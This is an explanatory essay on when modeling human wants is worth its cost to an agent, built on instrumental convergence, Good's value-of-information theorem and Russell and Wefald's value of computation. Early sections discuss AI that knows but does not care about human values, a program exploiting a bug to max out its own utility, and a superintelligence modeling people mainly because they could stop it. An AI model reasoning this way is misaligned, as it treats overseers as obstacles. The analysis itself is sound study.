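# How much modeling of human values pays for itself when inference is costly

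## What it costs an agent to learn what people want

In decision theory and artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal. People and firms are agents, and so are a growing number of computer programs. Most agents act among people, who can help them, block them or trade with them, so an agent with almost any goal gains from knowing what people want. This is true even if the agent doesn't wish them well. A burglar, for example, gains from knowing when a family goes on holiday. But learning about people takes time and effort, and using that knowledge takes more, so an agent that has to spend both has reason not to learn everything.

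### Why people's wants are worth knowing

This rests on a thesis that philosophers call instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals (goals pursued for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples include survival, resources, and information, which tends to help agents make better decisions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines the idea more precisely, counting an aim as convergent if an agent with randomly chosen final goals is more likely than not to pursue it. How much follows from the thesis is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading arguments fail to show that agents would pursue such aims to the point of catastrophe, but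 the usefulness of knowing what people want doesn't depend on a claim that strong.

Engineers have used models of other agents for decades. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the methods (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), lists dialogue systems that must work out what a user intends, tutoring programs that must spot a student's misconceptions, and security systems that reason about adversaries. Chess programs long played as though the opponent would never err, until researchers recognized that a program could do better by learning a real player's limitations and exploiting them.

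Even tasks that look impersonal depend on knowing something about what people want. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of designing a mass transit system for a new city, a task that is hard even to specify without some idea of the passengers. They also warn that a system that can predict what people approve of is well placed to predict their mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook.

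How much an indifferent agent needs people depends on its power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled a universe divided into regions, one of which people might occupy. Their agent has a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it, and this function may take no account of what happens in the people's region. Such an agent trades and cooperates only as long as that brings in more than taking resources by force. In either case, knowing the inhabitants would help it predict which bargains they would accept or what resistance they would put up. But the model leaves out the effort of learning this, because its agent already knows how every region responds to every action and picks the best strategy.

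### Why knowing is not sharing

None of this gives the agent a motive to adopt what people want as its own goal. An agent uses its current utility function to evaluate every option, including changing its goals. Suppose a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, a stock example in this literature, could rewrite itself to care about human welfare instead. It would predict that its future self would make fewer paperclips, so it would rate the rewrite poorly, however well it understood human welfare. Bostrom makes the general argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.

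*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this and shows where it fails. Its example is a chess-playing program with a bug in its text interface that would let it set its own utility to the maximum forever. The program will exploit the bug if it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at that time. If it overlooks how the change would affect its later choices, it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. But if it foresees that effect and judges it by its current utility function, it declines, because it would play worse chess. The paper proves that whatever this last kind of agent later turns itself into will still act optimally by the original function. So the argument holds for agents of this design, which is a natural one for a competent planner, but training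 might well produce other kinds of systems.

An agent can sometimes serve its current utility function better by changing it. Bostrom notes that if others can see an agent's goals, the agent may get better deals by changing those goals so that it really will keep its commitments. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds that the others must be able to observe the change at least in part, or they would have no reason to treat the agent differently. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, pointed out that an agent might delete part of a utility function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use, though Omohundro thought this unlikely. In all these cases the agent judges the change by its old goals, so it would come to value what people want only if that served those goals.

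*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality about means requires an agent to keep its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal never neglects a goal it has, because by the time the goal goes unmet, the agent no longer has it. In an online discussion, a critic used one of the paper's own examples to argue against it. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, needs two days to do it, and knows that she will lose the wish unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that if she decides not to press the button, she goes wrong when she makes that decision, while she still wants the wall blue. This seems right for any agent that plans two days ahead. Even if the paper's argument succeeds, it only removes a reason against changing goals. The paper does not predict that AIs will change their goals, let alone adopt human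 ones.

The difference between knowing what people value and caring about it became a lasting subject of dispute when language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, turned out to be good at common sense. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes one side as holding that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had expected such understanding to be very hard to produce and should now revise their views. It attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger the reply that their argument was always about getting an AI to care about human values: "The genie knows but doesn't care." *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* grants that an AI can know what people value without caring about it, but observes that today's models need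 to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early in their development. A system that has learned from human writing anyway may therefore need little extra learning to understand a good deal of what people want.

### The basic terms

A baker must decide tonight whether to bake white bread or rye. These are the baker's possible *actions*. White reliably brings in 100 dollars. Rye brings in 180 if tomorrow's customers want it and 20 if they do not. The baker thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they will, and this probability is a *belief*. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each is. This baker cares only about money, so the expected utility of rye is 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 20 = 84 dollars. White's is 100, so the baker bakes white.

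Suppose someone could tell the baker for certain what the customers want. The answer would be rye four times in ten, and the baker would then earn 180 dollars. Otherwise the baker would bake white and earn 100, for an average of 132. The *value of information* is the expected utility of deciding after learning something, minus the expected utility of deciding now, before subtracting any cost of learning it. Here it is 32 dollars. I. J. Good proved that in the standard model it is never negative. It is zero for information that would never change a decision, such as the customers' taste in music. Bostrom cautions that the standard model is idealized because it assumes that nobody values knowledge for its own sake and that other agents cannot see what the agent knows.

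A *human model* is anything in an agent that lets it predict what people will do, want or approve. Albrecht and Stone define a model of another agent as a function that takes in part of the record of past interactions and returns a prediction. What people do, what they prefer and what they would endorse on reflection can differ, but the calculation of costs and benefits starts the same way for each. The baker's model may simply predict demand from yesterday's leftovers. Suppose that the leftovers indicate the right bread nine times in ten, and that checking them costs nothing. Choosing this way brings in 124 dollars on average, so checking the leftovers is worth 24 of the possible 32 dollars. A survey of the customers could then add at most 8 dollars, so it isn't worth doing if it takes an assistant two hours at 20 dollars an hour, a cost of 40 dollars.

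### What the answer depends on

In a case like the baker's, whether a better model is worth having depends on how much it adds to the agent's decisions, what it costs to build and run, and how often and how strongly those decisions depend on people. The survey costs 40 dollars and adds 8 dollars for each day it covers. If it could ask what customers will want on each of the next six days for the same price, it would add 48 dollars, slightly more than it costs. Spreading a one-time cost of learning over many later decisions is called amortization. Strength of dependence, or decision relevance, is the extent to which learning a fact could change the agent's action, and how much the change would gain. If the mill has run out of rye flour, even a perfect survey is worth nothing, because the baker can't act on it.

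Some details about a person can improve predictions of their answers much more than others. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used opinion survey. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time. A model given each person's age, race, politics and similar details was right only 60.4 percent of the time. With the interview, accuracy reached 69.4 percent, and with the interview and the person's other survey answers, 72.8 percent. When asked again two weeks later, the participants repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. Guessing the same answer for everyone therefore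 achieved much of the accuracy, and a two-hour interview with each person added about ten percentage points.

Interviews and surveys did not predict how participants played games for real money any better than demographic facts alone. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with only the demographic facts. An agent that wants to trade with people might care more about predicting their behavior in those games than their opinions. Park and colleagues also did not tie the predictions to any decisions, so their results don't show how much greater accuracy is worth. The value of a ten-point gain may vary widely between agents, and some may not benefit at all.

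Agents also differ greatly in how much they depend on people. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge when it takes effort or storage. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. By contrast, an agent with unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one, would put a very high value on thinking better. As long as people could still stop it, much of that value would presumably come from predicting them.

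### Data, training and inference

To model what people want, an agent must gather data about them, train a model on that data, and run the model to make predictions, which is called inference. The baker pays the assistant for data, spends an evening finding the pattern in the replies, and spends a minute each night applying it. The agent gathers data and trains only occasionally and can reuse the results in later decisions, but it must run inference for every prediction.

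Park and colleagues' interviews took two hours of each participant's time, besides the surveys. Their main simulations used an existing language model that worked directly from the interview, with no special training. But the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, where a demographic profile takes a few lines, so the detail that raised accuracy also increased the computation needed for inference. Decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no tests, were about as accurate. They got 72.6 percent right using demographic facts and other survey answers, and they take almost no computation to run. However, they had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question, so they are no use to an agent that cannot foresee which questions will matter.

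Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, relied mostly on data and computing that others had already paid for. They assembled 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and trained an existing language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to predict them. The training took about five days on one graphics processor, which was inexpensive only because Meta had already paid far more to train the original model. In rough terms, the resulting model assigned a 64 percent probability to the choice a new participant actually made, compared with 57 percent for specialized psychological models and 56 percent for the language model before the extra training. But each prediction uses all 70 billion parameters, whereas a psychologist's model may be a few equations.

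An agent that deals with populations can manage with even fewer resources. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that needs no interviews or individual records and runs on a laptop. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than two large commercial models. Like the decision trees, though, it generalized less well to new questions, where it misplaced 4.7 percent of answers, compared with 3.3 and 3.7 percent for the large models.

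Some kinds of modeling are inherently hard to compute. Albrecht and Stone report that if an agent treats someone as a machine with a fixed set of internal states, finding the machine that fits the observed behavior is NP-complete, which means that no known method handles every case without the running time exploding as the problem grows. Working out a person's plans from their actions often involves exponentially many candidate plans. Simplifying assumptions reduce the computation but can make the model less accurate. An agent that assumes people always do the same thing in the same circumstances can learn quickly, but it rules out the possibility that they make mistakes. If it assumes that they never change, it doesn't have to keep updating its model, but its predictions will be wrong when they do change.

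In principle, an agent stops refining its model of people when the next refinement wouldn't improve its decisions enough to justify the extra computation. The baker reached that point after glancing at the leftovers. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's formula for the value of computation makes this comparison exact.

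## Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. An agent that could model people for free would therefore never have a reason to stop. But Good's proof rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for an agent that is trying to learn what people want.

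### An inspector and two plans

A builder must choose between two plans before an inspector rules on them. The bold plan has a utility of 100 if the inspector approves it and −50 if not. The standard plan has a utility of 45 either way. The builder thinks approval has a probability of 0.6, so the bold plan's expected utility is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. A builder who has to act now therefore picks the standard plan.

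Suppose the builder has a perfect model of the inspector. Six times in ten the model predicts approval, and the builder chooses the bold plan and gets 100. Otherwise the builder chooses the standard plan and gets 45. The average is 78, so the model is worth 78 − 45 = 33.

| | Inspector would approve (0.6) | Inspector would refuse (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan | 100 | −50 | 40 |
| Standard plan | 45 | 45 | 45 |
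| Better of the two | 100 | 45 | 78 |

Without the model, the builder has to pick one plan for both columns and can get at most the larger of the two plans' averages. With the model, the builder can pick the better plan in each column and get the average of the two columns' larger numbers. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, sum up Good's idea by saying that the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum average.

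### The proof

Good's argument, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out in full, covers any decision with a finite number of possibilities. Let *a* stand for an action, *s* for a state of the world (here, approval or refusal), *u(a, s)* for the payoff of the action in that state, and *r* for a possible result of looking (here, the model's prediction). Define

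g(a, r) = the sum over all s of P(s and r) × u(a, s).

This is the part of an action's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is *r*. With the perfect model, for example, the bold plan's expected utility of 40 is the sum of 60 from cases where the model predicts approval and −20 from cases where it predicts refusal.

An agent that acts now must choose the same action for every result. Each action's expected utility is the sum of its parts, so acting now is worth

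the maximum over a of [the sum over r of g(a, r)].

An agent that looks first sees some result *r*, changes the probability of each state from P(s) to P(s given r), and picks the action that is best under the new probabilities. Before looking, it has to weight the value of that choice by the probability of seeing *r*. Since P(r) × P(s given r) = P(s and r), the weighted value is simply the largest g(a, r), and looking first is worth

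the sum over r of [the maximum over a of g(a, r)].

The two expressions differ only in the order of adding and maximizing. Let *a\** be the best action now. For every result r, the largest g(a, r) is at least g(a\*, r), because the agent can still choose *a\**. Adding these inequalities over all results shows that the value of looking first is at least the value of acting now.

The gain is positive if some result with nonzero probability would make another action better than *a\**, and zero otherwise.

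*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in one line, which is easiest to see on a graph of expected utility against the probability of approval. Each plan is a straight line, and the builder chooses whichever plan is higher at the current probability. The builder's expected utility is therefore flat at 45 until the probability reaches about 0.63, then climbs to 100. A curve that follows the highest of several straight lines can bend upward but never downward. Information may raise or lower the builder's probability but doesn't change it on average, so with a curve of this shape, the average expected utility after the information arrives is never lower than before.

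### Imperfect models

Suppose instead that the model is right with probability *q*, whichever way the inspector leans, and that the builder follows it. If the inspector is going to approve, the builder gets 100 with probability *q* and 45 otherwise, an average of 45 + 55q. If the inspector is going to refuse, the builder gets 45 with probability *q* and −50 otherwise, an average of 95q − 50. Following the model is therefore worth

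0.6 × (45 + 55q) + 0.4 × (95q − 50) = 7 + 71q.

Subtracting the 45 the builder can get without the model leaves 71*q* − 38. Where this is negative, the builder should ignore the model and choose the standard plan, so the value of the information is max(0, 71*q* − 38). This assumes *q* is at least one half, because a builder could profit from a model that is usually wrong by doing the opposite of what it suggests. The information is worth 18.8 if the model is right 80 percent of the time and nothing if it is right less than about 53.5 percent of the time.

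Even the 80 percent model sometimes does harm. In 8 percent of cases it wrongly predicts approval, which leaves the builder 95 worse off than with the standard plan. In 48 percent it correctly predicts approval and the builder ends up 55 better off, so the average gain is 26.4 − 7.6 = 18.8. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, stresses that even true evidence can mislead, so the result is less obvious than it looks. The theorem holds because the agent expects, given its own probabilities before it looks, that the helpful cases will outweigh the misleading ones.

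### Who proved it before Good

In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects its evidence. For example, someone betting on a horse could work out its probability of winning just from knowing its jockey, or from everything known about the race. Good answered that acting on the probability based on more evidence has at least as high an expected utility.

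Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, but Ayer's bettor already had the evidence. Good replied that what we already know is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent that makes a series of decisions, showing that having more of its past observations in view never lowers the value it can expect from its next action.

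Several people found the theorem before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in the 1920s, in a two-page note that went unpublished for decades. His version covered imperfect evidence, which only shifts the probability of the thing the agent cares about. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a proof for repeated bets in 1931. Torsell illustrates it with a bag of coins that are fair on average, although the red ones land heads 80 percent of the time and the blue ones 30 percent. A bettor who sees each coin's color can choose a different bet for each color, and can still make the bet that suits the average coin. Leonard Savage included a general proof in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954.

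According to Pettigrew, Hosiasson proved something stronger. If an agent can learn from one source of evidence everything it could learn from another, the first source is worth at least as much as the second, provided that both take the same resources to use. So if inference took no resources, an agent should never prefer a coarse model of a person to a finer one that includes it. Pettigrew adds that this holds even if the agent doesn't know in advance which decision it will face, as long as it takes account of which one comes up.

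### When free information can hurt

Good assumed that the cost of collecting and using the evidence is negligible. Where it isn't, Pettigrew subtracts it from the value of the evidence, so the builder should use the 80 percent model only if it costs less than 18.8. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that even free information can keep an agent from ever acting, if there is always more of it, the agent can always put off its decision, and it never turns any down. Good compared choosing now with choosing after looking at the evidence, so his comparison doesn't cover an agent that never chooses.

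The agent must also update by conditionalization, which means replacing P(s) with P(s given r) when it sees *r*, and it must know that it will do this. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is about to receive a brain parasite that will make its host believe the opposite of what an experiment shows, so the prisoner has good reason to skip the experiment. Ordinary overconfidence can also make information harmful. If the builder follows a model that is right only 52 percent of the time, the result is 7 + 71 × 0.52 = 43.9, which is worse than having no model.

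An agent can also go wrong by ignoring how its evidence reached it. In an example of Pettigrew's, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A gamble yields 3 units of utility if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't, so its expected utility is minus one third, and an agent with no hint should refuse. But an agent that only rules out the color the owner didn't mention will give teal a probability of one half after either hint, so it always accepts and loses a third of a unit on average. If it took account of how the owner chooses the hint, it would realize that "teal or ochre" means ochre, and the hint would be worth a third of a unit to it. People choose what to tell others about themselves, so an agent that learns from their words faces the same problem.

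Good's agent has a single probability for each possibility. Many philosophers think that an agent with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead, and for such agents the guarantee can fail. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, a marble is drawn from it, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Now suppose the agent can learn which urn the coin picked. That urn might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the agent's probability of black would range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected utility from −1 to 3. An agent that always picks the option with the best worst case will then refuse the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, it would pay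 any price below 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

This result depends on how the agent chooses. Bradley and Steele prove that if the agent rejects an option only when another is better under every probability in its range, the agent may pay to avoid free information but never has to. They argue that no plausible rule for agents with imprecise beliefs does better. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, concludes from a similar example that Good's principle applies far less widely than many decision theorists maintain. This is true if imprecise beliefs are common. But an agent that settles on a single probability, however rough, and maximizes expected utility keeps the guarantee. Pettigrew shows that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can lose the guarantee even with precise probabilities.

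Finally, the theorem assumes that looking doesn't change the options or their payoffs. In an example Skyrms borrows from an Abbott and Costello film, someone lights a match to check that it is dry, which leaves it useless. Modeling people is a harder case because they may react to being modeled. Wheeler presents a game by the economist Martin Osborne that shows how this can hurt the agent that has the information. The version below adds a story and uses rounder numbers.

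A seller can make a buyer a plain offer or use one of two manipulative sales pitches. Exactly one of the pitches will work on this buyer, and at first neither the seller nor the buyer knows which. The buyer must choose a large or small order without knowing what the seller will do.

| | Buyer places a large order | Buyer places a small order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain offer | seller 6, buyer 2 | seller 2, buyer 1 |
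| Pitch that works | seller 9, buyer 0 | seller 3, buyer 1 |
| Pitch that fails | seller 0, buyer 0 | seller 0, buyer 1 |

A seller who has to guess between the pitches can expect only 4.5 from a large order and 1.5 from a small one, so the plain offer is better for either order size. The buyer can work this out and places a large order, and the seller gets 6. A seller who knows which pitch works does better by using it, whatever the order size. If the buyer knows that the seller knows, the buyer places a small order for protection, and the seller gets only 3. If the seller had secretly learned which pitch works, the buyer would still have placed the large order and the seller would have got 9. The knowledge therefore raises the seller's payoff by 3 if the buyer is unaware of it and lowers it by 3 if the buyer is aware.

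Savage argued that knowledge can't hurt because a person is "free to ignore the observation." A seller can also ignore an observation, but this helps only if the buyer believes the seller will. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) credits Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that other people's responses can make acquiring information harmful. An agent that depends on people's trust may therefore do better with a less detailed model of them, even if the detail is free.

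Good's theorem can also fail for agents that judge an action by what it is evidence of, as well as by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Suppose the agent may look into the closed box before choosing. It would then take both boxes whatever it saw. But taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty, so an agent of this kind declines to look. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for agents that consider only what their actions cause.

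### Why thinking is free for Good's agent

For modeling people, the most important assumption in Good's proof is logical omniscience, which means that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its evidence. Standard probability theory makes this assumption by giving a probability of 1 to whatever follows logically from what the agent knows. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, explains that even updating on evidence requires it, because an agent can't assign the evidence a probability under a hypothesis without knowing what the hypothesis implies. In the proof above, the agent "changes the probability of each state" as soon as it sees a result. This takes a line of arithmetic in the builder's case, but for an agent with a person's letters and purchases from the last ten years, it could take an enormous amount of computation, which Good's proof doesn't count.

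Wheeler quotes a 1967 draft in which Savage worried that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would, to comply with the theory, have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem applies to logical consequence of every kind.

Suppose the builder has a cabinet full of the inspector's past rulings, and a complete analysis of them would reveal what the inspector will decide. Good's agent has already done that analysis, so it earns 78 on average and gains nothing from further thought. A real builder who has only skimmed the files still puts the probability of approval at 0.6 and can expect only 45. The builder could close that gap of 33 by analyzing the files fully, without any new information about the inspector.

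Hacking's solution was to let agents be uncertain about logic. Pettigrew develops this by treating reasoning as a way of gathering evidence, and gives the example of a student who wants to know whether a formula is true in all four rows of a truth table. The student starts by considering the sixteen possible outcomes equally likely, so the probability that the formula is true in every row is 1/16. As each row comes out true, the probability doubles, until it reaches 1. Working out a row is like running a small experiment, which has a value and may use resources. Julia Staffel objects that a student who fills in a row wrongly would then be rational to keep reasoning from the mistake. Pettigrew accepts this, but says the fault lies in the original slip.

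On this view, whether to think about something is a decision like any other. Pettigrew describes a glazier counting the windows of the Chrysler Building for a valuable bid. If she overhears a remark from which she could work out which way Park Avenue runs, she should keep counting, because the answer is of no use to her. But if she overhears someone describing the symptoms of a stroke, she should stop and think. Savage suspected that a theory accounting for the time and effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. Good later considered that time and effort as well, and Russell and Wefald built on this work to say when an agent should stop thinking and act.

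## Russell and Wefald's value of computation

Good's theorem describes an agent whose thinking takes no time or effort, an ideal Good called Type I rationality. Type II rationality means maximizing expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. A Type II builder with the cabinet of the inspector's past rulings has to decide, folder by folder, whether to keep reading or pick a plan. In 1968 Good proposed that a chess program could decide in the same way which lines of play to examine.

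### Delay as a cost of thinking

Eric Horvitz and others at Stanford applied Good's idea to medicine, where long computation is a problem mainly because patients can't wait. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress, or her lungs may be failing. If they are failing, her heart may stop unless her doctors put her on a ventilator at once. If they aren't, the ventilator could harm her, because patients with severe lung disease can be hard to wean off it and may catch pneumonia in the meantime. A program advising the doctors has to compute the probability of lung failure from a large network of medical facts, and an exact answer can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size.

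Horvitz and colleagues therefore split utility into two parts. The object-level utility measures how good the final decision is for the patient, and the inference-related cost covers the time and memory that the program used in reaching it. When the two simply add up, the expected value of computation is

the expected rise in object-level utility − the added cost of inference.

They also define the expected value of perfect computation, which is the value of finishing the whole calculation instantly. For the builder with the cabinet, this is 33 units, the difference between skimming the files and analyzing them fully. No analysis can be worth more than that, so the builder can reject any that costs more than 33 units without estimating what it would reveal.

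A rough method that produces an answer in time can have higher expected utility than an exact one, even if the agent knows the rough answer will be worse. Horvitz remarks in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* that scarce resources "can convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics." So an agent that uses a crude model of a person is not necessarily reasoning badly.

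### The formula

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald generalized the idea in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated computations as actions that an agent can choose by expected utility, like any other action. The derivation below follows Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*.

At every moment the agent has a default action, α, which it would take if it had to act now. It can take α, or it can first perform a computation *S*. Write U(X) for the utility of the situation that results from doing X. The net value of the computation is then

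V(S) = U(S) − U(α).

A computation changes nothing in the outside world except that time passes, so its utility depends on what the agent does next. Suppose the agent acts as soon as *S* is finished, and let α_S be the action it then prefers. Let |S| be the length of the computation and TC(|S|) the utility lost by acting that much later. If U(α_S) and U(α) both stand for the utility of acting without delay, then

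V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|).

The difference between the first two terms is the benefit of the computation, and the third is its cost.

The agent can't use this formula directly, because it doesn't know the utilities. If it did, it would have nothing to compute. It has only an estimate for each action, which the computation may revise. Before running *S*, however, it can assign probabilities to the estimates it might end up with. Let u_1, …, u_n be the revised estimates for the *n* available actions, and u_α the revised estimate for the default action. The expected net value of *S* is

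the average of the largest of u_1, …, u_n − the average of u_α − TC(|S|),

where both averages use the agent's present probabilities for the revised estimates. This has the same form as the comparison in Good's proof, with the result of thinking in place of the result of looking, and with a cost.

The builder's default action is the standard plan, which is worth 45. Suppose that studying some of the files, at a cost of 6, would yield a prediction that is right 80 percent of the time. The prediction will be approval with probability 0.56, and the builder's estimate for the bold plan will then rise from 40 to 78.6. Otherwise the estimate will fall to −9.1. The builder would choose the bold plan in the first case and the standard plan, still worth 45, in the second, for an average of 63.8. Subtracting 45 for the default action and 6 for the cost leaves 12.8.

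Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, states the resulting rule for a program that plays board games. The program keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation has a positive expected net value, then makes the move that looks best.

### When a computation is worthless

Liu (1999) notes in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of the theory, that a computation may not be worthwhile, either because it doesn't change the action or because the time it takes outweighs its benefit. A model of the inspector that is right 53 percent of the time has no value because the builder would choose the standard plan whatever it predicted. Learning that the default action is even better than it seemed is worthless for the same reason. A model that is right 95 percent of the time has a benefit of 29.45, but it isn't worth using if it costs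 30.

An agent can often tell, without running a computation, that the result can't change its action. Suppose a game program is analyzing a move that currently looks second best. More analysis matters only if it could raise that move's value above the best move's. Russell derives tests for this from the positions the program has already examined. For example, if the opponent has a strong reply to the second-best move, the program doesn't need to study the opponent's weaker replies, because a sensible opponent won't choose them.

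Russell tested the method on the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, a standard technique that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines that can't affect the result. Russell's program won six of eight games against a version that looked six moves ahead. Both programs evaluated positions the same way. Russell's examined 76,371 positions, and the alpha-beta program examined 4,640,323, about sixty times as many, though most of that work made no difference to its moves.

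### What Russell and Wefald assumed

The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that the agent knows what its actions will bring about and is unsure only how good the results are. The formula still applies to the bold plan, because the builder can treat the plan's value as an unknown number that is either 100 or −50.

Delay must also reduce the value of every action by the same amount. Horvitz's patient is a counterexample, because waiting harms her only if she needs the ventilator. In such cases, the agent has to track how the value of each action changes with time. Similarly, if a seller spends a week studying a customer, the customer may buy elsewhere, which makes an offer worthless but doesn't change the value of doing nothing.

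Two further assumptions make the formula practical. The agent considers only single steps of computation, not sequences, and it values each step as though it had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald called the second assumption the single-step assumption. Without it, the agent would have to consider every way its computation might continue after *S*, the probability of each, and the action each would lead to. The two assumptions give the myopic rule, which is to stop as soon as no single step has positive net value.

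### The inspector with costs

Suppose the builder can reach four levels of accuracy by studying the inspector's files. The costs in the table are totals, so raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.8 costs another 5.

| Accuracy of the prediction | Value before cost | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 18.8 | 6 | 12.8 |
| 0.9 | 25.9 | 15 | 10.9 |
| 0.95 | 29.45 | 30 | −0.55 |

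The best accuracy is 0.8. Every improvement in accuracy makes the builder's decision better, as Good's theorem implies, but going from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 7.1 and costs 9. At 0.95, the builder would do slightly worse than if they had never opened the cabinet.

If the 90 percent model uses everything in the 80 percent model and adds to it, the builder should stop at the 80 percent model whatever it predicts. Moving up is worth about 6.9 if the 80 percent model has predicted approval and 7.4 if it has predicted refusal, and both are less than 9.

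This builder will be wrong about the inspector one time in five. Accepting that error is reasonable, because reducing it further would take more effort than it is worth to this builder. How much error is worth accepting depends on the builder's payoffs as well as on the inspector. The builder would stop sooner if the stakes were lower, and it could be worth going further if there were many decisions to make about the same inspector.

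In this example the myopic rule gives the right answer. The step to 0.6 gains 4.6 and loses 1 to computation, the step to 0.8 gains 14.2 and loses 5, and the next step loses more than it gains.

### Thinking as a series of decisions

The single-step assumption is a shortcut. To see how much it loses, we need to define what an agent would do without it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) do this in *Selecting Computations* with a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The model consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. In a metalevel decision process, these all describe the agent's own thinking.

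The states are what the agent might come to believe, and the actions are the computations it could perform, together with one that means "stop and act." A computation moves the agent from one belief to another, with a probability for each possible result, and has a reward of −c, where *c* is its cost. Stopping has a reward equal to the expected utility of the action that looks best at that point. If the agent performs *N* computations before it stops, the value of its policy is the average of

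the expected utility of the action it finally chooses − c × N.

A policy here assigns an action to each state of belief. For the builder, a state is the probability of approval given the files read so far, and the policy determines at which probabilities to open another folder.

In this setting, *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing that computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computation involved.

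Hay and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each folder costs 1 to read, the inspector should read at most 33 of them on average. In some cases the number of computations also has a fixed limit. Suppose an agent is choosing between two options. It knows the first option's chance of success, but the second's could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent can run simulations of the second. If success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.01, an agent following the best policy never runs more than 22 simulations.

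There isn't always such a limit. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time, and the other has a success rate of either one third or two thirds, each equally likely. If the agent simulates the second option and sees equal numbers of successes and failures, it is back at the belief it started with. If a simulation was worth running at the start, it is worth running again now, however many the agent has already run. An unlucky agent can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision was ever worth, even though it did the right thing at each step. The same could happen to someone studying a person whose behavior keeps giving balanced evidence.

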